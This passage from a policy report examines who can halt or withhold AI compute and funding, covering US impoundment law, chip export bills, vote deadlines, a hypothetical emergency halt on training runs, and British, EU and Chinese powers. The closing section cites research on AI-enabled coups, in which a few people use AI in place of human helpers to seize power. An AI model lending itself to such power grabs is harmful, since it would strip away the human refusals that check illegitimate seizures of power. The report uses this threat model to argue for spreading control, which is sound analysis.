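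Ueland told senators that he would not be "a stooge" or "a lackey", according to FedScoop's *Senate panel advances Eric Ueland's nomination to lead GAO in party-line vote*. He had not read GAO's findings against the administration, to avoid prejudging them, and he promised to consult GAO's lawyers about which cases he should stay out of. But if he took the post, he would have to decide whether to sue the office he had just left. Former heads of GAO also objected that the White House had skipped the congressional commission that is supposed to propose at least three candidates.

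Ueland still needed a vote by the full Senate after the committee approved him. Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican senator, has refused to let his colleagues include Ueland in a group vote on many nominees, according to Heckman (2026), in *Trump's GAO pick advanced by committee as Senate tees up year-end confirmation*. Republican leaders would have to find time for a separate vote before Democrats take over the Senate in January.

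The leadership of the Government Accountability Office matters more because the courts have made it difficult for anyone else to sue under the Impoundment Control Act. In August 2025 a federal appeals court ruled 2 to 1 that aid organisations could not use the act to recover frozen foreign aid. In early September a district judge still ordered the administration to release billions, including money in that year's pocket rescission. The Supreme Court suspended the order on 26 September and let about $4 billion expire.

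In a brief order, the Supreme Court found that the administration had "made a sufficient showing" that the act did not allow the organisations' lawsuit, and that the possible harm to the president's conduct of foreign affairs appeared to outweigh the harm to the organisations. The court said this was not a final decision on the merits, so the order did not approve pocket rescissions. The concern about foreign affairs would also carry much less weight in a dispute over chips for American universities.

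Grant recipients can sue under other laws. In July 2025 a Massachusetts court found NIH's grant terminations unlawful under the statute that forbids agencies to act arbitrarily. In August the Supreme Court voted 5 to 4 to let the administration proceed with nearly $800 million of the cuts while the litigation continued.

After the second pocket rescission, six states argued that Trump had violated the Constitution, the 1974 act and that year's spending laws. In another case, on 30 September 2026, Judge Jia Cobb delayed the expiry of $56 million for housing services while she considered it, according to an Associated Press report quoted by fedbudgetguy. Her order came hours before the deadline and covered only 7% of the $810 million. University researchers who lost their chips in the same way would have to find a judge willing to act within days.

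### AI and chip money

There is no known case of the Trump administration withholding money that Congress had approved specifically for AI computing. GAO's best-known findings on withheld funds concern vehicle chargers, medical research, schools, libraries and disaster relief. In the main dispute involving AI, the administration allegedly wanted to spend more on AI, using money meant for other research.

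The New York Times reported in autumn 2026 that the NSF had not distributed $1.4 billion that Congress had approved for research. Two sources said the administration wanted to use the money for other priorities, including AI and quantum computing, according to UA.News' *Lofgren questions NSF over $1.4 billion for research*. That was a fifth of the NSF's research budget for the year, though Anthropic spends as much on compute in about two weeks.

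An NSF spokesman said the agency had moved the money to its own priorities, which matched the administration's wider plans. Earlier, NSF staff had told Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, that grants were late because Congress had passed the budget late. If the late budget was the only reason, GAO might accept the late grants as a programmatic delay. NSF may still be able to spend the money, because its research appropriations usually last two years.

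The wording of the appropriation determines whether the NSF can lawfully move the money to AI. If Congress gave the NSF a lump sum for research, AI research would probably qualify, even if university scientists in other fields lost their grants. Moving the money to another agency would be harder to defend. At a hearing in July, Lofgren asked whether nearly $1 billion of the NSF's money was going to a $1.5 billion project backed by the White House, and whether it was connected to the Genesis Mission, an AI research programme led by the Energy Department.

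Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, denied that the White House chooses which proposals the NSF funds. He said he was not familiar with the details of the agency's money, according to FedScoop's *OSTP's Kratsios denies White House influence over NSF grants decisions*. His response left Lofgren's question about the $1 billion unanswered. Her party will control the House committees from January and can then demand the documents.

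The administration has been more open about changing how it uses chip subsidies. In August 2025 Intel was still waiting for $5.7 billion in CHIPS Act grants and $3.2 billion for a programme to make secure chips for the military. The government agreed to pay the $8.9 billion, but received about 10% of Intel's shares in return. This turned a grant into a purchase, though the government did not withhold the money in the end. In the same month the Commerce Department reclaimed up to $7.4 billion from Natcast, a nonprofit that the previous administration had chosen to run a national chip research centre. Congress did not vote on either decision.

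## Does a vote with a deadline check unilateral withholding?

A deadline for a vote limits a president only if the president loses when Congress does nothing. Some laws end an executive action unless Congress approves it in time, and others let it stand unless Congress passes a rejection that survives the president's veto. Congress often does not vote, so the outcome usually depends on which default the law sets.

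### Deadlines and defaults in four laws and a chip bill

| Law or bill | What starts the clock | Deadline | Special procedure in Congress | If Congress does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impoundment Control Act (rescissions) | The president's request to cancel money | 45 days of session | Limited debate, so a simple Senate majority is enough | The president must release the money |
| War Powers Resolution | A report due within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities | 60 days, plus up to 30 for a safe withdrawal | Dates by which committees and both chambers should deal with an authorisation | The president must end the operation |
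| National Emergencies Act | The president's declaration | One year, which the president can renew | A committee has 15 days to report a resolution ending the emergency, and a vote follows within three days | The emergency continues as long as the president renews it |
| Arms Export Control Act | Formal notice of a planned sale | 30 days, or 15 for NATO members and some other allies | Senators can force a vote on taking a resolution out of committee | The sale can go ahead |
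| AI OVERWATCH Act, House version | Notice of a planned export licence for AI chips | 30 days, or 60 in summer | A joint resolution blocking the licence | The Commerce Department can issue the licence |
| AI OVERWATCH Act, Senate version | A certification to two committees | 30 days, or 60 in summer | None | The Commerce Department can issue the licence |

Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act in December 2025. That month President Trump had said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China. The committee approved the bill 42–2 in January, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026).

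Under the House version, Commerce would notify two committees before it licensed chips such as the H200 for China, Russia or another "country of concern". Congress could then block the licence with a joint resolution, in a vote that PolicyRisk's summary of the bill, *AI OVERWATCH Act*, describes as expedited. Khawam (2026) explains in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* that the 30-day review comes directly from the law on arms sales. Commerce would have to refuse every application to export more powerful chips to these countries.

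The Senate version has no such vote. Republican Jim Banks, Democrat Elizabeth Warren and four other senators introduced their *AI OVERWATCH Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) in April. Commerce would send the committees the proposed licence and several certifications, including one that the buyer does not support a foreign military. It could issue the licence 30 days after sending them, or 60 days if it sent them between 10 July and 7 September, when members are usually away. Senators who objected could question officials, but stopping the licence would require passing an ordinary bill.

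In July 2026 Banks got the act into the Senate's annual defence bill. His office's summary, *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026), lists the certifications and an 18-month ban on exporting the most powerful chips to countries of concern, but no vote on licences. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval that negotiators needed to put the act into the final defence bill. The negotiators had changed the act very little, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Both chambers still had to pass the defence bill, and the negotiators had not released the text. If the final text follows the Senate version, Congress will get notice of chip licences and time to object, but no special vote.

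Even the House version would not check an official who withholds chips. It would let Congress block a licence that a president wants to grant, but a president who refused every licence would have nothing to notify Congress about. Commerce can also restrict access by issuing a rule, which needs no vote, as it did in November 2026 when it made it harder for Chinese companies to use large clusters of chips abroad.

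Democrat Raja Krishnamoorthi had proposed the opposite default in August 2025. His *No Advanced Chips for the CCP Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025) would ban exports of advanced AI chips to China unless Commerce approved and Congress passed a joint resolution allowing them, so Congress could block exports by not acting. According to Congress.wiki, a website that summarises bills, each shipment would need its own resolution, with a few exceptions, such as chips for US embassies.

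### INS v. Chadha and the end of the one-chamber veto

Congress once had an easier way to reject an executive action, called a legislative veto. Many laws let one or both chambers cancel the action with a resolution that never went to the president.

Jagdish Rai Chadha, a student born in Kenya, had overstayed his American visa. In 1974 an immigration judge suspended his deportation because of the hardship it would cause him. The immigration law let either chamber of Congress reverse such a decision, and in December 1975 the House did so for Chadha and five other people, without the Senate or the president taking part.

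In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court ruled 7–2 that the House could not do this. The court treated the House's action as making law because it changed the legal rights of people outside Congress. The Constitution requires both chambers to pass a law and the president to have the chance to sign or veto it. Two weeks later, the court also upheld rulings against vetoes by both chambers acting without the president. Justice Byron White, who dissented, thought the decision would invalidate similar provisions in nearly 200 laws.

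Majorities in both chambers of Congress could once end a national emergency or stop an arms sale without the president's agreement. In the mid-1980s Congress amended the laws governing both to require a joint resolution, which needs either the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

The decision affected deferrals, or delays in spending, differently. The 1974 act on impoundment let presidents defer spending but allowed either chamber of Congress to veto the delay. After *Chadha*, President Reagan continued to defer money for programmes he disagreed with, and Congress no longer had a valid way to veto these deferrals. The city of New Haven and others sued over housing funds. In 1987 a federal appeals court held that Congress would never have given presidents this power without the veto, so the president lost the power too. Congress wrote that result into law the same year.

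A law on halting AI training could run into the same problem. If a court struck down the vote and left the rest of the law in force, the official would have the power without the check. Congress can prevent this by writing into the law that the power ends if a court strikes down the vote.

A rule that ends an order unless Congress approves it does not conflict with *Chadha*, because the original law sets the end date and any extension goes through both chambers and the president. Either chamber can block an extension by voting it down or not voting on it, which gives each chamber much of the influence it lost in that 1983 decision.

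### How many votes it takes

Suppose an official has ordered a halt, the president supports it, and all 435 representatives and 100 senators vote.

| | The order lapses unless Congress approves it | The order stands unless Congress rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Votes needed to keep the order | 218 representatives and 51 senators, or 50 senators and the vice president | 146 representatives or 34 senators, to uphold the president's veto |
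| Votes needed to end the order | 218 representatives or 51 senators | 290 representatives and 67 senators |

If an order stands unless Congress rejects it, the president can veto the rejection, and 34 senators can then sustain the veto against the other 66 and the entire House. In 1986 Congress voted to block a sale of missiles to Saudi Arabia, and Reagan vetoed the resolution. Sixty-six senators voted to override him, one too few, so the sale went ahead.

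From January, Democrats will have at least 259 representatives and 56 senators, so they would need no Republican votes to refuse to approve an order. To reject one over Trump's veto, they would need up to 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators.

The figures for approval hold only if the law limits debate in the Senate. Without a limit, supporters of the order would need 60 senators to overcome a filibuster, so 41 opponents could block a vote until the order lapsed.

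### Rescissions need a yes from Congress

Presidents have often failed to get approval for rescissions. By GAO's count, Congress approved 461 of the 1,178 rescissions that presidents proposed between 1974 and 2008, or 39%. In 2018 Trump asked Congress to cancel about $15 billion. The House agreed 210–206, but the Senate voted 50–48 against bringing the bill to the floor, and the administration released the money.

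In 2025 Congress approved most of the cuts Trump requested. On 3 June he asked it to cancel $9.4 billion, of which $8.3 billion was for foreign aid and $1.1 billion for public broadcasting. The House passed the request 214–212. The Senate removed a $400 million cut to AIDS programmes and approved the remaining $9 billion 51–48. The House accepted that version 216–213 on 18 July, the last of the 45 days.

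It was the first time since fiscal year 1999 that Congress had approved a president's request under the 1974 act. The request would have had little chance if it had needed 60 votes in the Senate, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Trump Rescission Proposal Builds on Illegal Impoundments, Would Undermine Future Funding Deals*. The think tank, which opposed the cuts, objected that 51 senators could now undo a budget that had needed 60 to pass. But Trump still had to win votes in both chambers, and he dropped $400 million of the proposed cuts to do so.

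The same think tank describes how the administration got around the deadline. The administration froze foreign aid in January but did not send Congress the request until 3 June. In mid-April it had told Republicans in Congress what it planned to cancel. If it had sent the formal request then, the 45 days would have ended before 3 June. The approval rule could not end a freeze that the president had not reported. The president also needed no approval for that year's pocket rescission, because the $4.9 billion expired before Congress had to vote.

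The executive's conduct caused these failures, rather than the default, although the pocket rescission also relied on a gap in the law. An emergency power over AI training could avoid both problems if the time limit for a vote began when the developer had to stop training, whether or not the official had told Congress.

### The 60-day limit on hostilities

The War Powers Resolution also requires approval, but presidents have continued military operations without it. In 1999 President Clinton bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days over its treatment of Kosovo. A measure to authorise the air war failed in the House on a 213–213 tie. Congress did fund the operation, and Clinton's lawyers argued that this amounted to approval, although under the resolution a spending law counts only if it specifically authorises the hostilities.

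President Obama's air campaign in Libya passed the 60-day limit in May 2011. His administration argued that American forces were not engaged in "hostilities" because the operation was limited and they faced little danger. In June the House voted 295–123 against authorising the campaign. American forces took part until the end of October.

Under the resolution, the lack of a vote should have ended both campaigns. The presidents interpreted the law so that the deadline did not apply, and nobody could make them comply. Members of Congress sued each time, but federal courts dismissed the cases because the members had not suffered the personal injury required to sue. The deadline may have encouraged other presidents to keep operations short, but it is hard to show that any stopped for that reason.

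### Emergencies and arms sales

Congress has had more trouble when it has had to reject an action. In February 2019 Trump declared an emergency at the Mexican border, which he used to redirect $3.6 billion from military construction to a border wall. The House voted 245–182 to end the emergency and the Senate agreed 59–41. Trump vetoed the resolution. The House then voted 248–181 to override him, 38 votes short of the required two-thirds of those voting.

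The law let Trump keep the emergency in force by veto, even though clear majorities in both chambers opposed it. He did not have to ignore a deadline or a vote. Congress ended the Covid-19 emergency in April 2023, but President Biden signed that resolution and had already planned to end the emergency a month later.

Members of Congress can also disable their own fast-track rules. In March 2025, Republicans wanted to avoid a House vote on resolutions to end the emergency declarations behind Trump's tariffs on Canada, Mexico and China. They adopted a rule that no remaining day of that year's session would count as a calendar day for such a resolution, so the committee's 15-day limit could not expire during the session.

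Khawam reports that members of Congress have introduced about 300 resolutions of disapproval against arms sales since the 1970s, and that none has blocked a sale. He thinks the formal vote matters less than the private talks that precede it. The State Department tells the congressional committees about a planned sale weeks before the official notice. If a committee's chair or senior minority member objects, the department usually waits and negotiates.

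A few members can therefore delay a sale without winning any vote, but only while the executive cooperates. In February 2025 the Trump administration sent formal notice of $8 billion in arms sales to Israel despite such an objection, which the committee had no legal way to enforce. Khawam doubts that a similar custom would develop for AI chips under an administration that opposed congressional review.

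### A training halt that lapses without approval

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary renew a halt for 90 days at a time without asking Congress. Under a hypothetical alternative, an emergency order would lapse after 30 calendar days unless both chambers approved it by joint resolution. Committees would have 15 days to consider the resolution, each chamber would have to vote by day 28, and senators could not filibuster. An approved halt would last up to 90 days, and each extension would need another vote. The Secretary could not issue a second order based on the same facts.

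This rule would probably work better for a private training run than similar rules have worked for public money and military operations. The president still has the money after a rescission request fails and must release it, and still commands the forces after the 60 days for hostilities end. But a developer controls its own training job, so it could restart without the Secretary's help once an order lapsed. The government would then need another legal reason to stop it.

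The rule would also limit an official who used a halt to punish a company or help its competitor. The Secretary could impose 30 days of losses but would then have to persuade majorities in both chambers. But officials would keep their other powers, and a developer that feared an export order like the one Anthropic received in June 2026 might not restart its run.

Because of recesses, the length of the halt would depend on how the law counts days. For example, the Secretary might stop a run on 3 August 2027, when Congress is away from 31 July to 6 September and holds no short sessions.

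| How the law counts 30 days | When the halt lapses without approval | Length of the halt |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar days | 2 September, before members return | 30 days |
| Days of session, as for rescissions | 6 October | 64 days |

If the law counted calendar days, the deadline could pass during a recess, before Congress had considered the evidence. If it counted only days in session, the Secretary could more than double the length of the halt by issuing the order just after members left. The summer extension in the AI OVERWATCH Act gives Congress more time to question a chip sale, but here it would let the Secretary's halt run longer without anyone's approval. A safer law would count calendar days and require the leaders of both chambers to call members back for a vote.

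Secrecy is harder to deal with because the evidence might show how a model helps to make a biological weapon or exploit an unrepaired software flaw, and it would probably include the developer's trade secrets. A few committee members could study it in private, but up to 535 members would vote. Those who had read only a public summary might follow their party's leaders or vote no because they could not judge the danger. A closed session for all members would help, but it would lead to more leaks.

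The greatest risk is that a halt could lapse while the model is still dangerous. Congress might miss the deadline because of a dispute unrelated to AI. In July 2026, Senate Democrats voted against opening debate on the defence bill because of its cost and their opposition to the Iran war, according to *Tech* (2026), a news item on Senator Jim Banks's website. If a similar dispute held up an emergency vote, the developer could restart on day 31 even though its test results had not changed.

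Lobbying would also be easier for a developer, because it would only need to block approval in one chamber. Nvidia led a campaign that removed an earlier chip bill by Banks from the 2025 defence bill. Eastland reported that Banks told Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that the company had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight that chip bill.

One remedy would treat a missed vote differently from a no vote. If either chamber voted no, the order would end at once. If Congress had not voted by day 30, a federal judge could extend the order once, for 14 days, if the Secretary presented strong evidence of continuing danger. The government would still have to justify the halt, but a scheduling dispute would be less likely to restart the run. If Congress missed the second deadline, the order would lapse even if the danger continued.

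The developer might argue in court that Congress cannot vote on a single company. In *Chadha*, Justice Lewis Powell agreed with the result because he thought the House had acted like a court when it decided whether six named people could stay. The Constitution also forbids Congress to punish a named person or company without a trial. But in 2018 a federal appeals court upheld a law banning federal agencies from using software from the Russian company Kaspersky, because it saw the ban as a security measure rather than a punishment. The government could defend a temporary halt based on test results in a similar way, especially if Congress approved an order that the Secretary had already justified under general rules.

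The approval rule would not help if the Secretary refused to stop a dangerous run, because Congress would have no order to approve. Congress could pass a law imposing the halt itself, but that law would need the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

### Moratoriums imposed by a legislature

In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act, under which Congress itself would withhold future computing capacity. The bill would stop construction of new AI data centres until the country has federal safeguards for AI, according to International Business Times UK's *Bernie Sanders, AOC Push for Pausing Data Centres to Regulate AI Progress* (2026). It would also restrict exports of AI chips to countries without comparable safeguards. The Trump administration promotes rapid data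 centre construction, so the bill has little chance of becoming law while Trump can veto it.

No single official would decide to impose this moratorium, but it has no fixed end date. If ending it required Congress to pass new safeguards, 41 senators could prolong it by filibustering them, even if most members wanted construction to resume. The moratorium could also pressure opponents of AI regulation, who would have to accept some rules to restart construction. Like the Texas pause on grid approvals, the bill would affect later training runs more than current ones.

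Khawam warns that a ban written into law can outlast the reasons for it because Congress is slow to repeal laws. His example is the House's ban on exporting the most powerful chips to China. In the version Banks described in July, that ban lasts 18 months, so its supporters would have to win another vote to extend it.

A state legislature could put a similar end date on a data-centre moratorium. If the state stopped issuing building permits from January 2027 to the end of 2028, developers could apply for them in January 2029 unless the legislature voted to extend the moratorium.

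## Who decides in Britain, the European Union and China?

British ministers can cancel a public supercomputer without a vote in Parliament. In the European Union, governments share control of public supercomputers with the European Commission, the EU's executive. The Commission can also take a private developer's model off the European market. Chinese officials influence which chips companies buy and who gets subsidised compute. They publish some of their decisions, but others are known only from press reports.

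### The Edinburgh supercomputer

In October 2023 Britain's Conservative government announced an £800 million "exascale" supercomputer at the University of Edinburgh, one that can perform a billion billion calculations per second. It also promised £500 million for the AI Research Resource, a group of public machines for researchers and smaller companies.

Labour won the election in July 2024. By 2 August it had shelved both promises, according to Alliance News' *UK government cuts GBP1.3 billion of UK tech and AI funding* (2024). The university had already spent £31 million on a building for the machine. The BBC's *Government shelves £1.3bn UK tech and AI plans* reported that Peter Kyle, the science secretary, notified those affected. His Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) said the previous government had never put the money in the department's budget.

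Kyle denied cutting anything. He told a House of Lords committee that the programme "did not exist in the first place", according to Times Higher Education's *Kyle* (2024). He said he could have taken the money from the rest of his budget, asked the Treasury for more, or pretended that the project was going ahead. The Conservatives replied that officials had expected the department to underspend that year.

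Both accounts could be true, because one year's underspend would not pay for a machine that takes several years to build. But the Treasury did find money later. On 11 June 2025 the chancellor, Rachel Reeves, confirmed up to £750 million for a supercomputer in Edinburgh, according to the UK government's *Scotland to host UK’s national supercomputer as Chancellor confirms £750 million investment*. That was about ten months after the cancellation, and Kyle was still science secretary. The 2024 decision was therefore at least partly about priorities. (Anthropic spent about as much on compute and infrastructure every nine days in the third quarter of 2026.)

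Construction began in June 2026, according to EPCC's *UK's £750m supercomputer milestone as turf cut in Edinburgh* (2026). EPCC, the university's supercomputing centre, will run the machine. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the government's research funding agency, will own it.

UKRI expected the hardware to cost £300 million to £330 million, and could not invite bids until DSIT and the Treasury had approved its business case. In July 2026 it abandoned the planned public tender after concluding that national security exempted the contract from the usual procurement law, according to notices published by the Cabinet Office (2026). UKRI can still buy the machine, but without the usual public notices, outsiders will have more trouble spotting a delay or learning who caused it.

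### What Parliament votes on

The UK Parliament approves annual spending limits for each government department, with separate limits for investment and day-to-day costs. HM Treasury's *Supply Estimates* (2026) explains that Parliament does not vote on how a department divides the money within a limit. MPs can propose reducing the total but not increasing it.

Even reducing spending is difficult for MPs. According to the Institute for Government's *Government spending*, they debate only a few departments' plans, and the rest go into combined motions that MPs can reject but not amend. The House of Lords has no real say. Parliament holds no formal vote on spending reviews, such as the one that restored the Edinburgh machine.

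Suppose DSIT's investment limit includes £200 million for a supercomputer, and the science secretary cancels the machine in May. The department can generally spend the money on another project within the same limit. If it hasn't spent the money by 31 March, its authority to do so ends. Under the Impoundment Control Act, an American president would need Congress's approval to cancel such a project. British MPs can question the minister or, in an extreme case, bring down the government, but they cannot make the department buy the machine.

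A science secretary can cancel a large machine alone but needs the Treasury's agreement to start or restore one. Departments can usually spend up to certain limits with the Treasury's advance permission, but they need its direct consent to spend more, according to HM Treasury's *Novel, Contentious or Repercussive Spending* (2026).

Private training runs do not depend on these votes. To stop one, ministers might try to use the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which lets them make emergency regulations, including bans on specified activities, when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security. They would have to show that the need was urgent and that existing law was not enough, which would be difficult if the danger from a model had only been predicted.

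This act does set a deadline for a vote. The regulations lapse seven days after ministers present them to Parliament unless both Houses approve them. Even approved regulations lapse after 30 days, although ministers can then make new ones. If the Commons is not due to sit within five days, the Speaker must call MPs back within that time. No government has used these powers, even during the Covid-19 pandemic. They would be of limited use against training runs in American data centres, though an order might apply to staff in Britain who direct such a run, for example at Google DeepMind's London headquarters.

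### Who gets time on the British machines

UK Research and Innovation handles applications for the AI Research Resource (AIRR) under policies set by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK* lists the limits for the main application routes. New users can get up to 10,000 GPU hours (one GPU hour is one AI chip running for an hour), and small companies up to 20,000. In the round that closed in January 2026, larger projects could get between 50,000 and 150,000 hours over six months.

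Refusing an application for one of these awards can end an academic project, but it has almost no effect on frontier training because the awards are too small. The largest is enough to use about 34 chips for six months. The earlier GPT-4.5 example, a training run with 60,000 chips for 120 days, uses more than 1,000 times as many chip hours. Even Isambard-AI in Bristol, Britain's most powerful public machine in mid-2026, would need more than three and a half years for that run if its 5,448 chips worked at the same speed as those in the example.

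Two outside experts review each application for a larger award, according to Startup Mag. UKRI holds back most of the hours awarded to a team that hasn't used the machines before for the first month, until the team shows that it can use them well. The government also reserves some compute for its own priorities. For example, the UK government's *AI open access call* in 2026 covered fields such as nuclear fusion, medical research and quantum technologies.

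Ministers will have more direct control over the next machine. DSIT plans to spend £750 million on a new AI supercomputer, separate from the one in Edinburgh, and the first part should open in early 2028. The science secretary will make the final choice of host. DSIT will keep control of the access policy and can suspend or end the current search for a host at any time, according to its *Expression of Interest* (2026).

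### Europe's shared supercomputers

The EU and participating countries buy supercomputers together through the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, a public body based in Luxembourg. Its Governing Board consists of the Commission, which represents the EU, and the participating states.

Under the body's 2021 statutes, the Commission holds half of the votes on general matters and the states share the other half equally. The Commission can therefore block a general decision but cannot pass one alone. For decisions about a particular supercomputer, votes depend on financial contributions.

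The EU plans up to five much larger machines, called "AI gigafactories". Each would have more than 100,000 advanced chips and cost an estimated €3 billion to €5 billion, according to a note on the proposal, the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173 as regards EuroHPC* (2025). The Council, which consists of the member states' governments, adjusted the states' voting rights on EuroHPC's board for decisions about gigafactories.

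The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026) lets the EU cover up to 17% of the investment in a gigafactory's computing infrastructure and requires one or more participating states to contribute at least as much. A consortium, which can include private companies, pays the rest and the running costs. The EU and the states receive computing time in proportion to their contributions.

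If the infrastructure costs €3 billion and the states contribute exactly as much as the EU, the shares are as follows.

| Contributor | Investment | Share of computing time |
|---|---|---|
| EU | €510 million | 17% |
| Participating states | €510 million | 17% |
| Consortium | €1.98 billion | The remaining 66% |

The Governing Board selects the consortium and sets the conditions for using the EU's 17% of the computing time. Public bodies and smaller companies doing innovation work get this time free, and the board must reserve some of it for EU-funded research. The board cannot assign the consortium's 66% in the same way.

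Public funders can veto some of the consortium's decisions. A body made up of the Commission and the states that paid for the site must approve a change of ownership, a significant change in the site's strategic purpose, or access for a non-EU customer that might raise security concerns. If this body never answers, the consortium cannot go ahead.

A government can also block an EU-funded gigafactory in its own country by declining to pay its share, which it must commit before EuroHPC invites consortia to apply. It can refuse for any reason. A consortium could still build a data centre with private money.

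The European Parliament could not have blocked these rules, because the treaty required the Council only to consult it (the European Parliament's *European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC)* (2025)). The Council needed a qualified majority, so no single government had a veto either, though all of them voted in favour (the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2026)).

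Parliament has more influence over the money, because it must agree on the EU's budget with the Council every year. If they miss the deadline, the EU can generally spend up to one-twelfth of the previous year's amount each month. Existing programmes can continue, but a planned increase for gigafactories might have to wait.

### What the Commission can do to a private model

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which can perform many different tasks. The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning that they could cause serious harm on a large scale. The act presumes this risk when training a model took more than 10^25 operations.

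The Commission can demand documents and test a model, with access to its source code if necessary. It can order the developer to comply with the act and, if its tests raise a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, to reduce that risk. It can also restrict a model's sale in the EU, or have the model withdrawn or recalled.

A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €50 billion in revenue, the maximum is €1.5 billion. The developer can challenge a decision in the EU's courts, but must obey it in the meantime unless a judge suspends it. The act sets no end date for a restriction.

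None of these powers expressly covers stopping a training run for a new model. The act excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Under the act, a developer could still lawfully finish training a model that it could not sell in Europe, and sell it elsewhere.

The Commission can still learn about a run early. A developer must notify it within two weeks of knowing that a model will pass 10^25 operations. A run on the 100,000 chips in the earlier FRONTIER Act example would pass that number in about three days, so the notice could arrive months before training ended.

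The Commission could also argue that some duties begin during training. The act requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from a model's development, and the Commission's 2025 guidelines treat the main training run as the start of a model's life. But a developer's duty to manage risk is weaker than a power for the Commission to halt training, and a developer could argue that the exclusion for unreleased models takes priority. An order to stop training would probably end up in court.

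The Commission has a better case once a model is on sale. It could require the developer to fix a dangerous ability before offering an updated version in Europe, which might mean retraining the model. The developer would keep its chips and could use them for something else, as with the American export order against Anthropic in June 2026.

### Chinese rules and subsidies

China has published some decisions about which chips companies may buy. In May 2023 its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, announced that the American memory chip maker Micron had failed a security review. Operators of critical infrastructure had to stop buying Micron's products. AI servers need memory chips as well as processors. The regulator cited serious security problems but published no technical evidence and no end date for the ban.

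Published rules govern these reviews. The regulator normally has 30 working days for a first review and can add 15 in complex cases. If the agencies involved disagree, a special review follows, which should normally take 90 working days but can take longer. Micron's review took about seven weeks.

The government also favours Chinese products in its own purchases. Since January 2026, agencies comparing bids have had to treat qualifying domestic products as if they were 20% cheaper. If a foreign server costs 90 million yuan and a qualifying Chinese one costs 100 million, the agency treats the Chinese server as costing 80 million, which makes it the cheaper bid. The rule does not apply to private companies buying chips.

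Local governments in China subsidise compute through vouchers. In December 2024 Shenzhen announced up to 500 million yuan a year for companies that rent computing power to train models. A voucher generally covers up to half of a contract, to a maximum of 10 million yuan, so a company with a 30 million yuan contract would still pay 20 million. City officials decide who qualifies, but a company they turn down can still rent the chips at full price, so the city has much less control than if it owned the chips.

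China's national planners influence where data centres are built. In 2022 they approved eight regional hubs, several of them in western provinces with cheaper electricity. The hubs affect future capacity rather than any particular training run. China's 2023 rules on generative AI do not cover models that a company develops but does not offer to the public in China, so they do not regulate most training either.

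### Reported instructions to Chinese companies

Many of the decisions that matter most for training are known only from press reports. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China publicly summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied that the chip had any "back doors". The regulator did not publish a ban, but the Financial Times reported in September that the agency had told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop testing and ordering another Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D.

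In November 2025 Reuters reported that Chinese officials had told state-funded data centres to use only domestic AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them. The Financial Times reported that some provinces were cutting electricity bills by up to half for large data centres that used Chinese chips.

China's instructions on chip imports can change quickly, which can make it hard for companies to plan training runs. In mid-January 2026, according to Reuters, customs officials said Nvidia's H200 chips were not allowed into the country. About two weeks later, Reuters reported that the government had approved a first batch for several large technology companies.

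The reports rest mostly on unnamed sources, and the government has seldom confirmed them. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in October 2025 that the company's share of China's market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95% to zero. That drop is consistent with the reports, but American export controls contributed to it, so it does not show how much effect the Chinese instructions had.

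A company has few ways to challenge such a decision. Chinese law allows lawsuits against many administrative decisions, but it makes the results of data security reviews final. If an instruction is unpublished, the company may have no document to take to court. A company that depends on the same regulator for other approvals also has good reason not to sue. China's legislature, the National People's Congress, approves the national budget each year but does not vote on individual chip purchases or instructions.

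### The four questions in all three places

The table covers the main ways of withholding compute, money or access to a model. Of these, only Britain's emergency regulations end if nobody takes a further step.

| Decision | Who can act alone | Ground | How long | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain cancels a public supercomputer | The science secretary | None required | No limit | The project stays cancelled |
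| Britain bans an activity in an emergency | Ministers | An urgent threat of serious damage | 7 days after presentation to Parliament, or up to 30 days if both Houses approve | The ban lapses |
| An EU country declines to fund a gigafactory | That country's government | None required | Until it decides to pay | The country gets no EU-funded gigafactory |
| The EU restricts a model's sale | The Commission | A breach of the AI Act or a systemic risk | No fixed limit | The restriction continues |
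| China publishes a ban on a supplier's chips | The Cyberspace Administration, after consulting other agencies | National security | No end date in Micron's case | The ban continues |
| China privately tells companies not to buy a chip | A regulator, according to press reports | Often none published | Unknown | Companies probably continue to comply |

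## How many people should be able to say no?

One British minister can cancel a public supercomputer, and a few executives at OpenAI decide when a paused training run resumes. Giving more people a veto would make such decisions harder to abuse but also slower. A veto over starting a training run makes a dangerous run less likely, but if people can also veto stopping a run, any one of them can keep it going.

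### Protection against a few leaders

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make the main argument for spreading control in their 2025 paper *AI-Enabled Coups*. People who seize power illegally have needed help from soldiers, officials and engineers, any of whom might refuse. If AI systems could do that work, a few people with enough compute might no longer need their help.

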